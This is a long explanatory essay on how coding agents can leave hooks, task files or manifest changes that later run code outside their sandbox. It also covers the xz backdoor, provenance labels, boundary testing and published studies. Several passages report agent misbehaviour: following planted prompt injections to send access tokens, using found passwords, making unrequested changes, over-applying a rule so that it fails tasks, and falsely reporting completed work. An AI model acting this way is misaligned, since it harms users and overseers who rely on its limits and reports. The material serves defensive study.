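Docker tells developers who use clone mode to read the log and diff of the fetched branch before they check it out. The treasurer can start with the names of the changed files. If the task was to correct a wrong total, one source file should have changed, so a new editor task file is a reason to stop, even if nobody yet knows what it does.

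Keeping only the expected files and dropping the rest can break the project. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that renames a file and updates its path in a protected configuration file. Accepting only the rename would leave the configuration pointing to a file that no longer exists. It is usually better to reject the branch and ask the agent for a narrower change.

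Docker warns that, besides changing files, processes in its local sandboxes can write text to the laptop's clipboard, and it advises users to check the clipboard before pasting.

### Files to inspect separately

The files on Docker's list run code when a developer commits, pushes, builds or opens the project, so the review has to come before any of those actions. A developer who commits the agent's work to review it later may run a hook before the review.

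When the sandbox has no shared folder, the agent pushes its branch to a server for review. The push can start the CI service, which may run the agent's version of the CI configuration before anybody has read it. Teams can reduce this risk by giving the service no passwords when it builds unreviewed branches.

Docker advises checking the hooks folder separately because an ordinary diff omits it. The treasurer also has to check Git's local settings, which can now contain hooks too.

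With a direct mount, even reading the diff carries a risk, because Git prepares it using local settings that the agent may have been able to change. The treasurer should look at those settings in a plain text viewer before running Git in the folder. Clone mode avoids the problem because the agent can't write to Git's folder on the laptop.

A filesystem can give a more complete list of changes than Git can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, which holds back every change an agent makes until the user accepts or discards it. YoloFS works on files instead of commits, so its list doesn't depend on what Git tracks. To decide whether to accept a change, the user still has to know what the changed file can do.

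Docker doesn't require a trial build, though developers can do one inside its sandboxes. A trial build protects the laptop from anything the build does, but the next build could still do harm because a build script can behave differently on another machine. The treasurer can avoid a second build by copying only the finished page out of the disposable environment and publishing that.

### The xz backdoor

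A reviewer can read every changed file and still misjudge one, because a file's effect can depend on a program the reviewer hasn't seen. This happened in 2024 with xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an attacker using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the xz project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and added a backdoor in February 2024. On several Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loads the xz library, so the backdoor let the attacker run commands on those systems without logging in.

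The malicious code in xz was inside files that looked like test data. Testing a program that unpacks compressed files requires odd and damaged examples, and xz already had a folder of them. The project's README had long explained that people had made many of these files by hand, so no more readable source existed, and nobody expected to understand a new one by looking at it.

The day after adding the files, the attacker released version 5.6.0 as a tarball, an archive from which Linux distributions build packages. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, reported on a mailing list run by Openwall (2024) that one part of it, an altered build file, was in the tarball but not in the project's Git repository. Julien Malka explains that this file extracted the malicious code from the test files during the build.

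So the test program unpacked the test files as data, and the build extracted a program from them. Someone who had studied the whole repository would have found only the first use. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), says in *xz backdoor* that the files are harmless without the trigger, which was never in Git. The additional build file in the tarball didn't look suspicious, because the release process normally adds several such files.

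There were warning signs in early March, when a memory-checking tool began to report errors in the library. The attacker first committed a false fix, then replaced the test files with versions that avoided the errors. The attacker said the new files would be easier to reproduce, a believable reason to change files that nobody could read. Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. By then it had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora.

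Arch Linux responded on 28 March by building xz from the Git repository, which lacked the trigger, instead of from the tarball. The treasurer can likewise build from the exact commit that somebody reviewed, rather than from an archive or folder that the agent prepared. A patient attacker could have put the trigger in the repository too, but a reviewer would then have had a chance to see it.

A trial build of xz might not have revealed the backdoor either, because the altered build file added it only when someone was building a package for the Debian or Red Hat families of Linux.

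Records of authorship didn't help much. The tarballs carried the valid signature of a recognised maintainer. Git lists Collin as the committer of one suspicious commit, which disabled a security feature through a small typing error. According to the timeline, Collin probably missed the error, but the attacker could have forged the name. Records can also be wrong without an attacker. When GitHub closed the project's pull requests after the discovery, it recorded Collin as having closed them.

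### Mark of the Web

People often can't tell whether a file is safe by reading it, so a program can restrict the file based on where it came from. Windows supports this with Mark of the Web, a label it attaches to files from untrusted places, such as browser downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the label contains a number for the zone the file came from, such as 2 for a trusted site or 3 for the internet.

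For years, when someone opened a labelled document that contained macros, Office showed a warning with a button that enabled them. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for files from the internet, so a user who wants the macros now has to remove the label in the file's properties. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reports that Microsoft started a preview in April and a general release soon afterwards, but withdrew it because of user feedback. The release resumed on 27 July, and organisations on the slowest update schedule received the change in January 2023. The change applies only to Office on Windows.

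Office still runs the macros in a labeled file if the file is in a folder the user has designated as trusted, if a trusted publisher signed the macros, or if the user enabled them in that file before the change.

The label can also be missing even when nobody has decided to trust the file. Windows can store it only on drives that use the NTFS format, so a copy on a FAT32 memory stick has no label. Files that the OneDrive sync program downloads don't get one either. In both cases, Office treats the document as if it hadn't come from the internet.

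Microsoft calls macros a common way for attackers to install malware and ransomware, but its guidance includes no figures for attacks before and after the change. A fall in macro attacks would also be hard to interpret, because attackers can switch to other kinds of file. The change does at least prevent someone who opens a labelled attachment from starting its macros with one careless click.

The rule doesn't help with the treasurer's spreadsheet. The agent creates it on the laptop, so Windows doesn't label it as coming from the internet, and by default Office still offers the button when the treasurer opens it. If the treasurer then emails the spreadsheet to the other members of the club, Windows labels their copies and Office blocks the macros, so they get more protection than the treasurer did.

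### Keeping a label through copies and merges

Labeling files that agents write could close this gap. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products preserve each file's provenance, the record of who or what created or changed it, and distinguish between files that the user created, files that came with the project and files that the agent created.

For source code, the label has to persist when developers reorganize commits in Git. Git AI, a tool now part of OpenAI, uses the agent's hooks to record which lines the agent wrote. When somebody commits the work, Git AI stores this record in a note attached to the commit. Developers often combine several commits into one or move them onto a newer version of the project. Git then creates new commits with new identifiers, and the notes have to be transferred to them.

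They haven't always done so. Git AI (2026) reported in June that several teams had lost notes, or found them attributed to the wrong author, after such operations, and that it had fixed the causes. Entire, which makes another tool for recording agents' work, points out that Git doesn't upload notes by default and that some code-hosting services support them better than others. It therefore puts an identifier in the commit message, which usually stays with the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a label that disappears in an ordinary merge leaves "a confident but incomplete history". A reviewer who sees labels on some files may assume that a person wrote the others.

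A single file often has more than one author. The treasurer's manifest may contain lines from the original project, the treasurer and the agent. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for recording authorship, can mark each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, but it has no separate category for lines that came with the project. It also leaves implementers to decide how to handle storage, merges and code written by an agent's scripts.

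Recording the agent's work is much better than trying to recognise it afterwards. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects. Agents often sign their commits, but the signatures are optional, and Claude Code and Cursor both let users change or remove them. The researchers masked the signatures and tested whether programs could still find the agents' commits, which made up 5.9% of the test data.

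Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector ranked the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But at most a third of the commits that the detectors flagged were known to be by agents. Some of the others may have been unsigned work by agents. A flag could help a team decide what to review first, but it is too unreliable for deciding whether a hook may run. Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes, so an agent under an attacker's control could avoid detection by writing less.

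A cryptographic signature doesn't prove who wrote a commit either, because an agent in a Docker sandbox can use the treasurer's key to sign a commit that the treasurer has never seen.

### Labels that the operating system tracks

Git records only what somebody commits, so it misses hooks, local settings and the project's Python interpreter. Several research systems published in 2026 attach labels to the files themselves.

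*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks each exchange between an agent and its model. When the agent writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file with the exchange that led to it. If an unrelated program later opens or runs the file, AgentLoupe gives that program's actions the same label. In one of two case studies, an agent left a script that the system's scheduler later ran, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the original request. In the other, it linked a command in one session to an instruction written into a project file during an earlier session.

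AgentLoupe records events but doesn't block them, so it helps someone investigate after a hook has run. It slowed three test workloads by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a link or reports a false one.

Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), tracks sensitive data through files and processes, and restricts where any process that has accessed the data can send anything. But its labels last only for the session, and the treasurer may not open the agent's files until the next day.

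Flowsh, the shell that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores labels with the files and keeps them between sessions. Its labels describe influence instead of authorship. One part marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it. Flowsh computes the label of a command *c* from everything that could have affected it:

ℓ(*c*) = ℓ(what the agent has read) ⊔ ℓ(files *c* opens) ⊔ ℓ(sites *c* contacts)

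The ⊔ operator combines labels by keeping the stricter restrictions, so a command is trusted only if all of its inputs are. Flowsh holds back the command's file changes until it finishes, then compares the command's label with a policy. Suppose the treasurer's agent reads an unfamiliar web page about charts and then runs a command that changes a Git hook. The page is untrusted, so the command is too, and Flowsh asks the treasurer before applying the change. If the agent had read only trusted material, Flowsh would apply the change without asking.

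For the treasurer, knowing whether untrusted input influenced a file is more useful than knowing that an agent wrote it. If an agent writes most of a project, labeling its work hardly narrows down what to review. Tracking untrusted influence identifies the changes that a stranger could have steered, but not the model's ordinary mistakes, which can happen even when every input is trusted.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks and 19 attacks based on them, with three runs of each. They assumed that once the model had read the injected text, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. Eleven attacks were attempts to change a file that runs code later, such as a hook or an editor task file, and eight were attempts to send private data to the attacker. The table leaves out runs in which the injected text never reached the model.

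| Defence | Successful attacks, without approvals | Tasks completed, without approvals | Tasks completed, with approvals | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 51 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 49 of 51 | 6.7 |
| Sandbox modelled on Claude Code's settings | 3 of 39 | 39 of 51 | 39 of 51 | 5.7 |
| Read-only sandbox | 0 of 39 | 24 of 51 | 24 of 51 | 0 |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 30 of 51 | 45 of 51 | 1.2 |

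The results with approvals assume an ideal user who refuses every action that the attack influenced and accepts all others. Real users make mistakes, and the experiment doesn't test whether Flowsh's explanations help them decide. The low number of requests still helps, because users have less chance to form a habit of accepting. In 39 of 45 attacks with approvals turned on, the first request was for the attack itself, with no harmless requests before it. Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the unrestricted shell across these tasks and 89 harder command-line tasks.

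### Programs that check the label

Git doesn't store the file attributes in which Flowsh keeps its labels, so a fresh clone has no labels. Flowsh handles this better than Office does because it gives an unlabelled file a default label, which can be "untrusted". Losing a label then means some extra requests for the user. Office treats an unlabelled document as local, so losing a label can restore the button that enables macros.

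But only Flowsh and tools that use its software library check its labels. Its example policy requires trusted influence for writing to hooks and similar files, but lets untrusted commands write elsewhere in the project without asking for approval. If a web page leads the agent to add a package to the manifest, Flowsh applies the change and labels the manifest untrusted. The treasurer's package manager then reads the manifest as usual, because it doesn't check the label.

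Microsoft could make Office check Mark of the Web because it makes both Office and Windows. No single company controls all of Git, the editor, the package manager, the spreadsheet program and the agent's harness. Until their developers agree on a similar label, somebody has to check the agent's files as part of releasing them from the sandbox.

The treasurer would also need a way to clear the label after a review. Flowsh keeps a file marked as untrusted even when the user approves the change, so a manifest that the treasurer has read carries the same label as one that nobody has read. Removing Mark of the Web records a decision to trust a file, but that decision also covers whatever an agent later writes into it. For agents' files, the approval would have to be tied to the exact content that the treasurer reviewed, as Codex does for hook definitions, and the label would have to return when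 the content changes.

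## Test the boundary and weigh the evidence

Most of what the treasurer knows about these controls comes from the vendors' own documentation. The treasurer can test whether the controls work on a particular laptop, with its own versions and settings. Published studies and reports of real attacks then help the treasurer judge which failures are likely.

### Harmless markers

A marker is a small program that only adds a line to a log. The tester makes a practice copy of the project on a machine or account that holds no passwords, then sets up the marker as an ordinary hook or task, following the product's manual. A new line in the log means some program acted on the file.

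It helps to keep two logs, one in a folder that the agent's commands can't write to and one in the workspace. A line in the first log means the marker ran outside the sandbox. The second log records markers that ran inside it.

Each file-program pair needs two tests. In the write test, a fixed command inside the sandbox tries to change the file. In the read test, the tester puts the marker in place by hand and then uses the outside program normally.

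| Could the sandboxed command change the file? | Did the marker run outside the sandbox? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pair still needs a control |
| No | Yes | Only the protected path prevents harm |
| Yes | No | Something else stopped the program, and the tester should find out what |
| No | No | Two controls apply, or the program doesn't use the feature |

With Codex's default protected paths, Git's local settings should fall in the second row, and the editor's task file should fall in the first once the treasurer runs the task.

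Neither test involves the model. A model that refuses to edit a Git hook once may edit it later, so its refusal doesn't show whether the sandbox would block the edit. The write test should also cover files that don't exist yet and folders created during the session, because some Linux sandboxes set their list of protected files at launch and don't update it.

The tester also needs to run every marker with the control turned off and check that a line appears in the log. Otherwise, an empty log may only mean that the marker's setup was wrong.

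Markers test only the pairs on the list. To find readers missing from the list, the tester can have the operating system record, over a normal day's work, which programs open the project's files and which programs those start. Datadog Security Labs recommends combining several details of each new process: the program that started it, the full path of the program that ran, the folder it ran in, its environment and the time. Any one of these is a noisy signal on its own, because agents and editors legitimately start Git all day. A program that starts from inside the workspace before the user has typed a prompt deserves particular attention.

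### Repeat the tests after every update

A passed test applies only to the versions tested. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running Git before the trust prompt, but the behavior later came back. A user who had kept the old marker test could have detected this by running it again.

The correct result of a test can also change between software versions. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scanning the Harness* that a project setting that turned off Claude Code's permission requests stopped having any effect in version 2.1.257. A tester who expected the old behaviour would have misread the result.

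The tests need repeating when any program in the treasurer's table changes, including Git, the editor and its extensions. Many of these update themselves, so scheduling the tests is safer than relying on somebody to notice an update. If a test involves the model, the log should also record which model answered. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared four coding agents and found that one had used its default model instead of the planned one, and another had recorded two different models within single steps.

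### What 300 clean runs can establish

If the operating system blocks a write to a protected folder, it will normally block the same write every time, so repeating that test 300 times on one version adds little evidence. Repetition is useful when the outcome varies, for example when a model sometimes follows an injected instruction or when the result depends on which of two programs reaches a file first.

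Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

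| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of its runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100. In Dhuri's experiment, a three-step task in Claude Code cost about 78 cents at list prices, so 300 runs would be affordable, at around $230.

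The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If a tester runs ten projects 30 times each, and every project always gives the same result, there are only ten observations, and the limit is 26%, not 1%. When comparing scores, Dhuri allowed for this by resampling whole projects instead of single runs.

The limit also applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose one in 10,000 possible settings files gets past a check. A tester who draws 300 files at random has about a 3% chance of finding one, but an attacker who knows about the flaw will use such a file every time. The difference between Codex's safety check and PowerShell was a flaw of this kind, since most ordinary commands would never have revealed it. Against an attacker who chooses the case, more random runs are a poor substitute for a protected path or narrower permissions.

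### Written rules and an enforced limit

Many teams put a file of rules in a project and expect agents to obey it. Dhuri tested whether such a file works as a security control, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the run in October 2026. In the test, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts off.

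Three of the agents also faced four temptations:

- A service refused a request, while a forbidden older route would have completed the job.
- A powerful password lay in a file beside a destructive command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A project file recommended an invented package.

Dhuri tested each agent on five versions of each temptation with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length. This gave 15 runs for each temptation in each of these three conditions. For the three temptations that involved a network service, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests without consulting a model.

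With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Without the gate, and with only the neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in three of those. In 3 of the 15 runs with a planted instruction and no gate, the agent sent a request to the planted address, and two of those requests included the token.

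Dhuri could not determine whether the rules file changed how often agents crossed the three network boundaries. By mistake, all the runs with no file and with the rules file took place behind the gate, which made crossings impossible. The zeros from those runs therefore don't show how the agents would have behaved without the gate. A run with the gate off would have served the same purpose as the marker that should work.

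The invented package had no gate, and no agent added it in the 15 runs without a file or in the 15 with the rules file. By the calculation above, the upper limit on the rate is 18% for each group of 15. Dhuri gives 22% because the study's intervals divide the 5% between the two ends. These zeros are real, but they are still compatible with an agent adding the package in one run out of six.

One result hints that the rules helped. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used a password it had found, while with the file its only attempt to use one stopped at the gate. But this was one of many secondary measures, and Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove that the rules made the difference.

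The rules also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests of its code from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied one rule more strictly than the tasks required. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 steps, Codex reported that it had completed the task when its code failed most of the hidden tests. A tester should therefore rely on logs that the agent can't change rather than on the agent's own account.

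Dhuri's experiment gives good reason to prefer an enforced limit to a written rule when somebody can define the limit in advance. It doesn't test the treasurer's problem directly, because the gate controlled network requests and no outside program later acted on the agents' files. The experiment also had an unplanned boundary, because Dhuri's software had accidentally left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys.

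### Risky settings in public projects

Kapner and colleagues, most of them at Red Hat, measured how often public projects contain agent settings that warrant review. They started with 9,295 GitHub projects and kept 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were "setups", which combined at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as hooks and MCP servers. The other 511 were mainly collections of skills.

They found a security exposure in 409 of the 2,660 setups, or 15.4%. The three types overlap:

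| Exposure | Setups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves a broad range of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| Settings that approve a broad range of commands in advance | 67 | 2.5% |

Of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% left at least one package version unpinned. The program that such a configuration file starts can therefore change even if the file does not, as with the page builder's formatter.

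Kapner and colleagues counted declarations in files without running any of them, so the 15.4% is not a rate of exploitable projects. Some maintainers may want the broad permissions, and a sandbox may limit what those permissions allow. The number of exposures could also be higher, because nobody measured how many the scanner missed, and its rules leave out some build tools and Git permissions that can run code. The projects came from places where people advertise agent tools, so private company projects may differ.

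The study also shows that checking one program with another can miss errors they share. A second program's results matched the scanner's almost perfectly, but both programs wrongly classified permission to use a common file-search tool as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, that permission excludes the tool's dangerous uses. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. The two programs agreed because the same team had written both, and only a comparison with the agent's documented behaviour exposed the error.

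### Agents that do more than the task requires

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks from 115 real projects that measures whether agents change things they were not asked to change. Its "boundaries" are the limits of the task, not permissions that the operating system enforces, so an agent could cross one without escaping any sandbox.

The highest rates came from tasks in which the agent only had to run or test a function. Claude Code left behind unrequested files in 79% of these runs, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Typical examples were draft scripts and newly installed packages. These are the worst combinations of agent and model. The lowest rates for any combination were 2.5% for unrequested files and 0.5% for environment changes.

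The models are also old now. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a small Qwen model. A language model judged the environment changes and agreed with human reviewers in 92.5% of 200 sampled cases.

Written rules alone had little effect here either. Averaged over all 11 measures, the misbehaviour rate rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents, another open-source agent, and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Narrower editing tools, combined with rules chosen for each task, reduced the rates to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. But agents could still bypass the new tools with the ordinary file editor or the command line.

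For the treasurer, the study shows that agents may well write files that nobody requested. It doesn't show how many of those files could make another program run code, or whether any of them later did. A forgotten test script, for example, is only clutter unless a test runner outside the sandbox runs it.

### Attacks seen in use

Researchers used their own tests to demonstrate the flaws in Pillar's series and GitSpawn. Attackers have also used project files against real developers, mostly through features that worked as documented.

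Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) describes attackers who pose as recruiters and give developers a coding exercise. The campaign dates from at least December 2022, and Microsoft has recently detected it at customers, including media companies. In earlier versions, the victim ran a malicious package. More recently, the victim opens the exercise in VS Code and accepts the trust prompt, and a task in the project then installs the malware.

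Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* attributes the campaign to a group aligned with North Korea. In March 2026 the company found more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious task files on public hosting sites. These figures don't count victims, because one developer can infect several repositories and the attackers operated some of the repositories themselves. The infection spreads when a victim uploads the task file with other work. Attackers with access to a victim's computer also added code to old commits while keeping the original author and date, so a reviewer would see no sign of the change in the project's history.

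The malware avoids running on CI servers and in some cloud sandboxes, so a clean trial there would be weak evidence that a project is safe on a laptop.

Attackers targeted coding agents' hooks in May 2026. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five npm packages, published from two accounts within an hour, that imitated well-known packages. Each ran malware during installation and carried a Claude Code hook meant to run it again whenever a session started. SafeDep warns that the hook can remain after a user removes the package. OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026) records three of the five packages. Neither source reports how many people installed the packages.

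A larger attack began on 11 May. According to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, a self-spreading program compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, and added hooks to Claude Code and VS Code settings to keep itself running. Microsoft found a variant in more than 400 npm packages. In these cases the malware wrote the hooks itself, often with the developer's full permissions. Sandboxing the agent would help only if the agent had installed the package inside the sandbox.

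Pires, Zi and colleagues describe in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* how, in June, an attacker added hooks for Claude and Gemini and an editor task file to one of Microsoft's repositories. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that GitHub responded very quickly but that the number of affected users is unclear. The figure of 73 counts the repositories that GitHub disabled, and HaystackID's *When the worm targets the assistant* cautions that the public record doesn't establish that they all carried code for agents to trigger.

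Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts attacks on agent tools in at least 14 of 59 campaigns it tracked. It found no CVE number for any of the 59 while the attacks were under way. This fits the pattern of attackers using intended features, but it is partly because CVE numbers are for flaws in products, and OSV gives malicious packages a different kind of number. Updating every program would have done little to stop a hook or task that worked as designed.

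### Three causes

A dangerous file can come from a hostile project, from an agent misled by injected text, or from an agent that makes a mistake or oversteps to finish its work. The evidence for these three sources differs a great deal.

| Cause | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile project | Real attacks through editor tasks, install scripts and agent hooks | Reliable numbers of victims |
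| Agent misled by injected text | Controlled experiments and researchers' demonstrations | A documented attack in which the agent wrote a file that later ran outside its sandbox |
| Agent's own mistake or overreach | Frequent unrequested files and routine changes to manifests | A measurement of how often such files run outside the sandbox and cause harm |

The evidence is strongest for attacks through hostile projects, which worked without deceiving a model. The editor or the agent's harness ran the code because the project contained it. Protected paths don't help, because the file is there before the agent starts. The treasurer needs trust prompts, a disposable environment for unfamiliar projects, and a package manager that keeps install scripts disabled.

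Injected text can make models act, as it did in the CapScope experiment and in Dhuri's ungated runs. Phoenix Security lists hidden instructions in agents' files among the methods attackers have used. But the presence of a hidden instruction in a project doesn't show that a model obeyed it, let alone wrote a hook or a build script as a result. This route is well demonstrated, but there is little public evidence of its use. Few developers record which text led to which file, so some attacks could have gone unnoticed.

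For the third cause, there is plenty of evidence that agents write files that run code. Sharma and colleagues saw agents add dependencies without being told to, and Do and colleagues saw them install packages that the task didn't require. Most of this is ordinary work, and nobody has shown how often it leads to harm outside a sandbox.

The rule of three is most useful here because nobody is picking cases to make the agent fail. A set of 300 varied and independent runs on the treasurer's usual kind of work can give a fair upper limit on how often the agent makes such mistakes. The same runs would be very weak evidence about how it handles a hostile project or a skilled prompt injection.

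It can be hard to tell afterwards why an agent made a change. In one of Dhuri's runs with the neutral file, Codex added an invented package that a project file had recommended. The new line of code would look the same whether an attacker had planted the recommendation, a colleague had written it in good faith, or the model had invented the name itself. A record of what the agent had read would help to distinguish these cases.
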